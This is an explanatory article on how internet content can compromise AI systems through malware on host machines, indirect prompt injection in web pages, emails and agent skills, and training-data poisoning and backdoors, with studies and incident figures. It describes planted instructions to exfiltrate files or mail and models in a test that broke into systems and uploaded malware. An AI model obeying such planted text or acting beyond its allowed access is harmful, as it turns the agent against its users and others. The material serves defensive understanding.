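# Could an advanced AI become dangerous by picking up malware or harmful instructions from the internet?

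## What would it mean for an AI to catch something from the internet?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the coding assistants built on the same technology, run on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Such a system takes in material from the internet both in training and in use. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of web text. Later, when people use it, it opens web pages, downloads files and runs code that strangers wrote. Some of this material is malicious, such as software that steals passwords or web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems. Anyone can also publish harmful text in the hope that a developer will train on it. The worry is that such material could make a working AI system dangerous, much as a virus cripples a computer. Whether it could depends a good deal on which part of the system the material reaches.

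### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers produce these weights through training instead of writing them by hand. They do not program a model with rules or fill it with stored answers, as BYU-Idaho's *How Large Language Models Are Trained* explains.

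The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Training looks for weights that make this probability high, on average, over the whole collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage involves billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computing, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Teams filter the collection beforehand to remove duplicates and some harmful material, but it is too large for anyone to read in full.

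After pretraining, a model can continue a text but do little else. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) demonstrates this by giving two versions of one small model the same message, in which someone overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The version fresh from pretraining continues the message, because nothing has marked the message as one side of a conversation. Post-training teaches the model to reply. Developers train it further on selected examples, then reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, using people's judgements or automatic checks such as whether code works.

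After training, the weights stay fixed. A conversation does not change them, however long or unpleasant it gets, and a million people can use the same weights at once. Developers do revise their models with further training, sometimes on material gathered from use, but that is a separate step they choose to take. The context changes from moment to moment. It is all the text the model has available, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and any pages it has opened.

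A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software and give it tools, such as a browser, a memory or a command line. The model writes a request, such as to open a web page. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then predicts what should come next based on the updated context. This loop can run for hours. In this setup, the model's output leads to actions, and text from a stranger's web page enters the same context as the user's request.

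### Three ways in

A computer calculates a model's output from the model's weights and context. Content from the internet can therefore interfere with the computer, the context or the weights.

Malware interferes with the computer. It can change files and running programs, copy stored passwords or give someone else control, and it stays until someone removes it. The people who look after the computer are the ones in a position to notice it, using virus scanners and network logs, which long predate AI. The affected computer often doesn't hold the model, since a coding agent's commands may run on the customer's computer while the model's weights are stored in the provider's data centre. Malware still matters to AI because agents have access that an attacker could use. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, note that agents on GitHub, the website where programmers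 share code, frequently have permission to change a project, a command line to work with, or access to the project's stored secrets.

Planted instructions interfere with the model's context, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of recruiting software that tells a language model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may do so. A language model predicts the next token from all the text it receives, without the separation that a database can keep between commands and data. Developers try to mark off the applicant's words from the recruiter's, but they are adding this distinction to a technology that doesn't make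 it.

The effect lasts while the planted text remains in the context. The model's weights don't change, so a new session shows no trace of it, but starting one doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. The user may well miss the planted text, because a person and an agent can receive different content from the same page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of the AI-directed instructions collected from the web were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. An operator has a better chance of noticing the text if there is a log of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, as David C recommends.

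Text in the training data changes the model's weights. Pretraining draws on personal websites and blog posts, so anything a person publishes online may help shape a future model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this point in an October 2025 study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Planting text in the training data to alter a model's behaviour is called data poisoning. Its effect persists in every copy of the model unless later training overwrites it. It is also the hardest of the three to notice. A poisoner may aim for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the context, and ordinary tests will miss it because they do not contain the trigger. In the study, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models that are small by current standards.

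Protecting a model from hostile text it reads while working requires different defenses from protecting its training data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats an attacker who controls a page the model may later open separately from one who can influence what it trains on. Its remedies for hostile pages include labels showing where text came from and tight limits on what the agent may do. It lists checks on the origin of data sets and scans for planted examples as remedies for poisoned training data.

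*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) instead groups corrupted training data, memory and weights together, because all of them persist. An agent's saved notes are hard to classify. They outlast the session, as weights do, but they are text and affect the agent only when it loads them into its context again. It seems best to count them with the context, because an operator can open the notes, find the bad line and delete it, which nobody can do with a weight.

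### What "harmful instructions" can mean

For an AI, catching something from the internet could mean three things that need to be distinguished. The AI could learn how to do harm, for instance by reading a recipe for a poison. It could carry out a command it finds there, such as an order to send a private file to a stranger. Or it could acquire a harmful disposition, a lasting tendency to act badly across many situations whether or not anybody has told it to.

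Developers try to set dispositions deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long statement of the values the company wants its models to show, and most of it concerns how to weigh considerations, including in situations that no rule anticipated. Roughly, a disposition differs from a command in that it affects behavior even where nobody has given an order.

Nearly every capable model has plenty of knowledge that could be used for harm. Pretraining text includes chemistry textbooks, reports of computer break-ins and crime novels, and a model cannot predict them well without learning much of their content. Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting a poisoner's next line and a detective's, so it learns to continue both. Post-training is largely an attempt to determine which of the two the model will resemble when a user asks for help. The same knowledge also has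 protective uses, since a model has to be able to recognise malware to warn anyone about it.

An AI can also recognise a hidden instruction without obeying it, for example by flagging it as an attack. To find attacks on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo had a language model judge whether the hidden text in each of some 4.9 million items was an attempt to steer an AI. They marked the hidden text as data, which makes a model less likely to obey it but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Most of the hidden text was harmless, such as notes to human editors, and only 43 of the items proved to be attacks.

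Commands are also distinct from dispositions. An agent that obeys a hidden order to forward a file may have no tendency to forward files otherwise, in which case the behaviour stops when the order is removed. Obeying the order also requires no dangerous knowledge, since forwarding files is ordinary office work. Backdoors are harder to classify. A backdoor's trigger looks like a command, but it can be a meaningless string, and the model's tendency to react to it is stored in the weights. A backdoor is therefore probably best described as a disposition that the trigger activates.

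Knowing something dangerous, obeying a harmful command and having a bad disposition are logically distinct, but they may well be connected in practice. Knowledge makes an obeyed command or a bad disposition more damaging, and training on harmful text might shift a model's dispositions as a side effect. Establishing such a shift would take evidence about how training generalises, beyond the fact that a model has learned how a poison works.

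### One software library, three routes

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add charts to a website. The agent finds a suitable library (a package of ready-made code), opens its description page and installs it from a public registry. Suppose too that the publisher has put malware in the package and harmful instructions for AI agents on the description page.

The package contains malware. When the agent installs it, the malware runs with the agent's permissions on the programmer's computer and copies the passwords stored there. The language model's only role was choosing the package, and the outcome would have been the same if the programmer had installed it by hand. Once someone notices the theft, the programmer removes the malware and changes the passwords, but the model doesn't need to be repaired.

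The description page contains a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to send the project's private settings to an outside address. The instruction is in a comment that the website does not display, so the programmer sees nothing odd in a browser, but the agent receives the raw text, including the comment. If the model obeys, the agent sends the settings using its own legitimate tools, and there may be no malware for a virus scanner to detect.

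Such pages exist, though they are rare. Nakibly and Babo checked the description pages of the two million most popular projects on GitHub and found hidden text addressed to AI systems in 107 of them. In 80 of these, the text was only meant to steer what visitors' agents write. Four were attacks, consisting of two different texts and copies of them. One text, added by the project's lead developer, instructed visiting agents to buy a particular digital token. The other instructed coding agents to run a long sequence of downloads and training jobs without asking the user first.

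Text can also lead an AI to install malware. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that a file planted in a customer's downloads folder had told a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, overstates the case. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in the company's own tests. The text does not have to be malicious. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes an August 2026 finding that documentation meant for AI systems, on 120 domains, contained unclaimed references. A criminal could exploit these to supply the code that agents install.

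Some months later a developer collects the description page as training data, which is ordinary practice. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes an open family of code models whose training data included documentation from npm, PyPI and other registries, as well as GitHub discussions. The search for documentation started from lists of the most popular libraries, so an obscure malicious one might never have been included, and a hidden comment might not survive the conversion to plain text.

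Even if it does survive, the model does not carry out the instruction during pretraining, when it has no user and no tools. Training only adjusts the weights slightly, making this kind of text easier to predict. The model gains faint knowledge that some description pages contain such sentences. One page among billions is unlikely to do more. Someone who wanted a backdoor would instead write many pages that repeatedly tie a trigger to a behaviour. The poisoned documents in Anthropic's study contained no commands, only ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish.

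If the poisoning did work, however, the programmer could no longer fix the problem by deleting the library. Someone using the new model a year later would have no reason to connect its behaviour with a charting library.

### Is it like a virus?

An AI picking up harmful content from the internet is in some ways like a person catching a disease. The AI encounters the content during ordinary use, often from sources that look respectable, and whoever passes it on may not know they are doing so. An affected system can appear to work normally. As with hygiene, the precautions are to reduce exposure and to limit the damage a single exposure can do.

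Planted text affects a model differently from the way a virus affects a computer. A virus is code, and a processor that runs it follows it exactly. Planted text instead changes the probabilities of what the model will produce next, so the same sentence may work on one attempt and fail on another. That makes it less reliable than a virus, but also harder to screen for. A virus scanner can look for known code, whereas an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly, which is why David C is wary of filters that block known phrases.

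Human infection is a poor guide to what happens after an AI catches something. Someone who recovers from measles is immune, and someone who spends a month reading propaganda remembers it. A model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so it begins the next session unchanged, and a trick that worked yesterday may well work again until the developer retrains the model or changes the software around it. The analogy also fails for poisoned weights, because every user is already dealing with a copy of the same model and the problem doesn't have to spread from one copy to another.

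There are better comparisons for planted instructions. David C prefers the "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a privileged program that an unprivileged user tricks into acting for them, and calls language models "inherently confusable". The Decoder reports that researchers at Google DeepMind likened hostile web content to manipulated traffic signs in front of a self-driving car. The car works properly but responds to a sign that somebody has changed. Neither comparison suits poisoned training data, which is more like a forged page in a school textbook.

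### What counts as dangerous

The word "dangerous" is better reserved for corruption that harms the user, harms others or causes humans to lose control of the system. Much corruption is only a nuisance. For example, the poisoned models in Anthropic's study produced gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger, which isn't dangerous in itself.

An agent harms its user if it leaks their passwords, deletes their files or spends their money. It harms others if a stranger turns it against somebody else's network, or if it inserts a flaw into software that thousands of people will install. Loss of control is a narrower idea, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report names three conditions: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity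 to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.

Hijacking an agent is not enough to meet that definition. The user has lost control of the agent, but the attacker has gained some, and ending the session will often solve the problem. To cause loss of control in the full sense, content from the internet would have to give a system a harmful propensity that outlasts the session, or direct a system to escape its overseers when it already has the capability and access to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes systems that someone designs or instructs to undermine control from misaligned systems, whose own tendencies conflict with what developers or users intend. It describes misalignment as the more common concern.

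## Can ordinary malware infect an AI model?

Ordinary malware can't infect a language model's weights the way it infects a computer, because the weights are not a program. But it can infect the computer that runs the model, or the one where an agent runs its commands. This has happened at several AI companies and to users of AI agents, and an attacker who controls one of these computers can do a lot of harm without changing the model.

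### Why weights do not run malware

When somebody uses a language model, the computer's processor runs an ordinary program that loads the model's weights into memory. To predict the next token, the program turns the context into lists of numbers and does arithmetic with these and the weights. The weights affect the results of the arithmetic but not which program the processor runs.

A model processes malicious code that arrives as text with the same arithmetic it uses for any other text. If a user pastes the source code of a virus into a chatbot and asks what it does, the program converts the code into numbers, as it would a poem, and nothing executes it. Someone could also hide a virus in the model's weights, since tiny changes to many of these numbers hardly affect the model's output. The virus would do nothing until a separate program extracted and ran it, as with a virus hidden in a photograph.

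The program that does the model's arithmetic may have bugs, and an attacker might exploit one with a specially prepared file or message. That would infect the computer rather than the model. More importantly, an agent can run code it has read, so reading malicious code can be the first step of an infection.

### What malware can do around the model

Most of the malware in recent attacks on AI developers steals passwords and keys (long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other). A programmer's computer often stores keys to cloud servers, private code and paid AI services, so an attacker who infects one laptop can get into many other systems.

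Malware can also change the files that control an AI assistant. According to the security company Tenable, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Mini Shai-Hulud struck in May 2026 and searched developers' computers for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and other coding assistants. It added a command to the settings it found, which made the malware run again whenever the developer started a session with the assistant. Fogel (2026), writing for the company Pillar Security, describes a June successor named Hades that put settings files like these into every code project its victim could change, including 73 belonging to Microsoft. Opening an infected project in certain coding tools started a password stealer. The tools ran the added commands without involving the model. But Hades also planted rules files for the coding tool Cursor, which passes such rules to its model as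 instructions.

Attackers can also misuse the permissions of an agent that is working normally. In August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool downloaded 4.6 million times a week (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). The project's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), reports that these versions were available for four hours. They searched users' computers for sensitive data and posted it publicly on GitHub. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* explains that the malware checked whether the victim had installed command-line agents from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, and used a written prompt to get them to help with the search.

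Finally, malware on a machine that stores the weights could replace them, for example with a version of the model that the attacker has trained to contain a backdoor. This would change the model's dispositions. Replacing weights is much harder than stealing passwords, because the weights of the big commercial models are in their providers' data centres and the substitute has to be good enough that users don't notice. It is easier with an open model, which anyone can download and retrain. None of the organisations cited in this section reported that attackers had altered a model's weights.

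### Model files and datasets that contain code

People who run models on their own computers usually download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Many of these models use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in method for saving data. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved data, and one of those steps can be to run a system command. Anyone who loads such a file therefore runs any command its creator put in it. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning model files, demonstrates this with harmless files that print "Yippie!" when loaded.

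The weights in a malicious pickle file may be fine, because the attack happens while the computer unpacks the file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) notes that researchers have found many malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. The site checks pickle files against lists of permitted and forbidden operations, but such lists are never complete. Formats that store only the numbers, such as safetensors, avoid the problem.

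An attacker may not need a trick with file formats. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a model-loading script that downloaded a password stealer for Windows. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the fake was the site's top trending item within 18 hours, with more than 240,000 downloads. Its 667 likes came mostly from automated accounts. There were probably far fewer infections than downloads, since a victim had to run the script on a Windows computer.

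Datasets can also include code, such as a Python script that downloads and prepares the data (techscoop, *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines that July, the first step in an intrusion by an AI agent. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

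### Attacks through trusted software

Modern software relies on packages that other people wrote, which rely on further packages. If attackers take over one package, they can send malicious code to everyone who installs its next version. This is called a supply-chain attack, and AI developers are exposed to it for the same reasons as any software company.

TanStack is a popular set of free packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers exploited weaknesses in the project's publishing process to release 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages spread the Mini Shai-Hulud worm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that attackers compromised more than 170 packages across several projects that day.

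Two of the affected computers belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware gained access to some of the company's internal code and stole a limited number of credentials from it. That code also contained signing certificates, which a computer uses to check that an app comes from OpenAI. Someone with these certificates could have tried to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign of this, but it replaced the certificates and asked everyone with its Mac apps to update the apps. It also found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, or had altered its software. These findings are OpenAI's own account of the breach, though it brought in an outside forensics firm.

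The French AI company Mistral fared worse. The worm infected a developer's device, and malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models then appeared in the public registries for a few hours. According to Mistral (2026), the JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version collected passwords on Linux computers as soon as a program loaded it. The company found no impact on its wider infrastructure.

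A similar attack in March 2026 hit LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' models in the same way. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says two malicious versions, built to steal keys and database passwords, were available for about 40 minutes. The project believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. LiteLLM has around 3.4 million downloads a day, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026). At an even rate, that would be about 94,000 in 40 minutes, although many users would have received an older, safe version that their projects specify. Others may have received the malicious version without knowing they used LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks install it automatically.

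A human programmer or an agent could easily have installed any of these packages, because they came from the usual source under their usual names. One simple precaution is to refuse packages that are only a few hours old, since malicious ones are often reported within that time. OpenAI was already introducing such a setting in May, but the two employees' computers did not have it yet.

### An agent can be tricked into installing malware

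Unlike an ordinary program, which installs the components its programmer listed, an agent often decides what to install while it works, based on what it reads. A criminal can therefore deceive it much as they would deceive a person, for example with a familiar name, good ratings or a plausible excuse.

Add-ons for agents, known as skills, give criminals an easy way to do this. A skill is a folder of instructions in ordinary language, often with small programs for the agent to run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing a skill typically gives it all the user's permissions, with little checking. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries, ran the suspicious ones in isolation with fake passwords as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. One offered to do arithmetic but also gave an outsider control of the computer.

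A skill can be harmful even when its instructions and its programs each look harmless. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after every edit, which sounds sensible. The script uploads the file to a stranger's server, which might be fine if the user had asked for online storage. Only someone who considers both together can see that the skill steals presentations. The agent is following the instructions of a skill that its user installed. It is not malicious, and its model contains no malware.

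Zhao and colleagues also checked 66,157 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, and confirmed 627 as malicious. That is nearly 1%, compared with less than 0.2% in the study by Liu and colleagues. These percentages mostly reflect the activity of a few criminals. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills on ClawHub, and one actor was responsible for more than half of those that Liu and colleagues found. By July 2026, all the skills from ClawHub's two biggest offenders were gone, and only 23 of the 627 could still be identified in the marketplace's records. Neither study shows how many people installed a malicious skill.

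Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in the first big wave of attacks there, early in 2026, twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. The most common trick, used by 607 of them, was to claim that the user or agent had to install other software first. Websites used to fool people in the same way, before language models existed, by offering a video that would supposedly play only with a special player. Just two of the 703 skills rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals, which is closer to what people may imagine when they hear of an infected AI. Even these two changed only text in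 the agent's context, not the model's weights.

Models can also cause malware to be installed by inventing software packages. When asked for code, a model may recommend a package that doesn't exist but has a plausible name. A criminal can find out which names models tend to invent, register a malicious package under one of them and wait for someone to install it. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user in a hurry asked for help with a nonexistent package, and 16 of 17 models responded as if it existed. The largest supplied an installation command, examples and a security tip. In another example, a model attributed an imaginary package to Microsoft, which would make a user less likely to check it.

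This problem has become smaller, though mainly for open models. An earlier study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist (summarised in *PackMonitor*, 2026). The average was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with five newer models and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. All five invented the same 104 package names, so a criminal who registered one of them could attack customers of several AI companies at once.

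Criminals don't seem to have taken much advantage of this so far. Churilov checked the registries again in November and found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had been registered. One of the 25 had contained malware, which the registry had removed. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep them out of criminals' hands. At least 23 other names that models suggested had hosted malware in the past. These findings show that the opportunity is real, but not that a model's suggestion has led anyone to install malware.

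Churilov did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it. A lookup would show that nobody has registered a name, and the agent could then choose another package. But once a criminal has registered the name, the lookup will find a real package, perhaps with a convincing description. The agent would need to judge whether the package is trustworthy, which is also hard for people.

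### Malicious code in the training data

Malware in the training data does not run during pretraining, which only makes the model a little better at predicting similar code. Later stages of training are a partial exception, because developers often have the model write and run programs as practice. If one of those programs installs a malicious package, the package can infect the training machine as it would any other computer.

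A model can learn to write malicious code from examples of it. Current models can already do this, and can use the ability outside the laboratory. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them with internet access. They stole login details and uploaded malware to legitimate code repositories. Testers had relaxed the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and the models were trying to complete their tests. The incident is therefore strong evidence that models can carry out such attacks, but much weaker evidence that they tend to attack people unprompted.

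Removing malware from the training data would probably not remove a model's ability to write it. Much malware consists of ordinary operations, such as reading a file and sending it somewhere. The backup script in the PowerPoint example is short, and any model that can write a program to upload holiday photos could write it. Whether the script is harmful depends on whose files it sends and whether the owner agreed. As with other dangerous knowledge, having the ability doesn't by itself make a model inclined to use it.

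### What an infected computer means for the model

An attacker with full control of the computer that runs a model can read everything its user types, add instructions to the context and change the answers before they reach the screen. The model's weights could still be unchanged, in which case a copy on a clean computer would behave normally, but the user might reasonably conclude that the model has turned bad.

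The owner can check whether a file of weights has been altered by comparing its checksum with the developer's. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. LiteLLM published checksums for its safe releases after the attack so that users could verify their copies. If the checksums match, the model is the one the developer released, and the damage is confined to the rest of the computer. A match does not show that the developer's version was safe.

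For that reason, the most worrying place for ordinary malware is inside the company that trains the model. An attacker there could alter the training data or software, changing the weights before anyone calculates a checksum. Every customer would then receive the altered model from the official source. The TanStack attack reached some of OpenAI's internal code, although the company found no evidence of anything worse. To give a model harmful dispositions, an attacker would still have to make changes that survive the rest of training and go unnoticed in testing, which takes much more than password-stealing malware.

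## Can a web page take over an AI that reads it?

Yes, a web page can take over an AI agent that reads it, though usually only until the session ends. Without any malware, text on the page can make the agent work for whoever wrote the text instead of its user. This is called indirect prompt injection, and people have already planted such text on thousands of pages. Most of it is crude, and some is a joke or a plea to be left alone. The best models now resist nearly all of it, but an attacker who can practise against an agent still has a good chance of finding something that works.

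### How a planted instruction becomes an action

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise their inbox. The model's context then contains the developer's instructions and the worker's request. The model writes a request to open the inbox, and the software around it fetches the emails and adds their text to the context. One email, from a stranger, includes an instruction in white text on a white background for the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address.

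The model then predicts what should come next, based on everything in the context. Normally it would write a summary. If the attack succeeds, it writes a request for the email tool to forward the messages. The software carries out this request like any other, because it has the usual form and doesn't show which sentence led to it. The model may then write the summary too, leaving the worker no reason to suspect anything.

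This example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. As the company notes, the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. A web page works the same way, except that the attacker waits for agents to visit. The site's owner may know nothing about the attack. Pages often include advertisements, embedded documents and scripts from other people, and Anthropic counts each of these as a possible route for an attack.

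### Why the model can't just ignore it

As with the CV in the recruiting software, the model receives the stranger's email and the worker's request as one sequence of tokens. Developers add markers to separate the two, but the markers are also tokens, and they change the probabilities of what the model produces next, just as the rest of the text does. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions helps a great deal, but no part of the calculation checks who wrote a sentence and stops the model from acting on it.

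An agent trained never to follow anything it reads on a web page would not be much use, because people ask agents to install a program using the directions on its website, fill in a form according to its notes, or deal with the requests in today's email. All of these tasks involve following text that somebody else wrote. Whether the agent should obey a given sentence depends on what the user wanted, and a model can misjudge that.

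Attackers try to make the AI misjudge the instructions they plant in web pages. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, classified the tricks in the planted instructions it had found. About 85% of them were social engineering, the kind of persuasion that also works on people. The writer may pretend to be an administrator, or present the order as a security update or a compliance test.

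Some instructions to AIs on web pages aren't attacks. Unit 42 begins its article by asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. This request is worth following, but it has the same form as an attack because it is also text from a stranger about what the agent should do.

### What people have planted on the web

Khodayari and colleagues ran the largest search so far for planted instructions. They checked 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They added about 3,300 results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. This gave 31,206 matches, about half of which were something else, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The other 15,387 were real instructions to AI systems, on 11,722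 pages.

That is about one address in 124,000 in the main archive. The true figure is probably higher, because the search would miss unusual wording and most other languages, and the archive contains little from social media or other sites that require a login. Many of the instructions stay online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

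Most of the roughly 70% that browsers do not display were in headers, which are information a web server sends along with a page. People had hidden most of the others too, for example with tiny letters or text that matched the background. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible to a human reader, but about 1,600 had disappeared by the time they checked.

Around 80% of the instructions came from the sites' own operators rather than hackers, and only 1.4% came from visitors' comments. The writers' aims varied a good deal. Some instructions had more than one aim, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

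| Apparent aim | Instructions | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote something | 1,521 | Give this product a good review |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal secret keys |

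Some of these are jokes. One page has an instruction for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times, and a musician asks them to stream a song several billion times instead of training on it. Others are defensive, as when an employer uses a job advertisement to tell any AI writing an application to begin by announcing that it is a bot. The employer would probably call this a fair test, though an applicant who relies on an agent would consider it sabotage.

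A small share of the instructions would be destructive if an agent obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues counted 157 that contained commands such as deleting files or databases. Even these often look more like annoyance at AI companies than serious attempts at crime.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, after searching several monthly versions of the same archive. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and had people review the results. It found pranks, advertising, requests for AI systems to keep out, and some helpful notes from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include the right background. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their time.

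Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and few used the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. But the number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, but a small number that grows by 32% is still small, so the rise is better evidence of growing interest than of growing harm.

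Unit 42 describes a more criminal set of cases from data its company collects. The most elaborate was a scam site selling "military glasses", which contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI that checks ads to approve it. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to somebody's PayPal account. One promoted a phishing site that imitated a betting company.

Unit 42 shows that criminals are trying the technique but gives much less evidence about whether they succeed, so its claim that attackers have "actively weaponized" it may give the wrong impression. It rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, so an order to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would ever obey it. It also knows of no confirmed case in which the trick against advertisement checkers worked on a real system.

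Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found instructions with the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools, though it found no coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues likewise found that 54 basic texts, with small changes, accounted for 95% of the instructions. But people also copy jokes and keep-out notices from each other, so repetition is weak evidence of crime.

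### How well these instructions work

To test whether models obey such text, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions from their collection, each on a real page. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials, and read the answers to see whether the model had followed the instruction instead.

It did so in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. The models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received a page as plain text, with the smallest models reaching 8%, but only 1.1% of the time when they received the page's underlying code. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the code that somebody hid the instruction, such as a comment marker or a font size of zero. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the planted sentence looks like any other.

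The lowest figure, 0.2%, was for the complete response from the web server, but it overstates the model's resistance. About a quarter of those trials ended in an error instead of a summary, mainly because the text was too long for the model, so they didn't show whether it would resist.

The two commercial models in the study flagged the planted instruction in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the smallest models. In six cases, a model identified the instruction but still followed it, for instance warning the user about it and then switching to German.

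These rates apply only to models that were just writing summaries and had no tools for sending email or spending money. The instructions were also written for any AI that read the page, often by people who were joking. A criminal who wanted to hijack a particular agent would put in more effort.

### How often leading models give way under attack

Developers test this by attacking their own models or hiring others to do it. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It then collects attacks that worked on several models and tries them on new ones. The attackers try to make the agent steal private data, delete files or make payments, for example. An attack success rate can refer to one attempt or several, so reports need to state the number of attempts.

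Anthropic reports results from September 2026 for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. The estimated chance of hijacking Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, it was 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5% for the new model with fifteen attempts on an almost identical set of attacks, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

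Astra also faced OpenAI's own automated attacker and resisted 99.79% of its indirect attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the attacker's success rate against Sol as 3.77%, or about one in 27.

These are large improvements. When Anthropic was introducing a browser agent in August 2025, attacks on it succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without added protections, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025). The tests have changed since then, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is clear.

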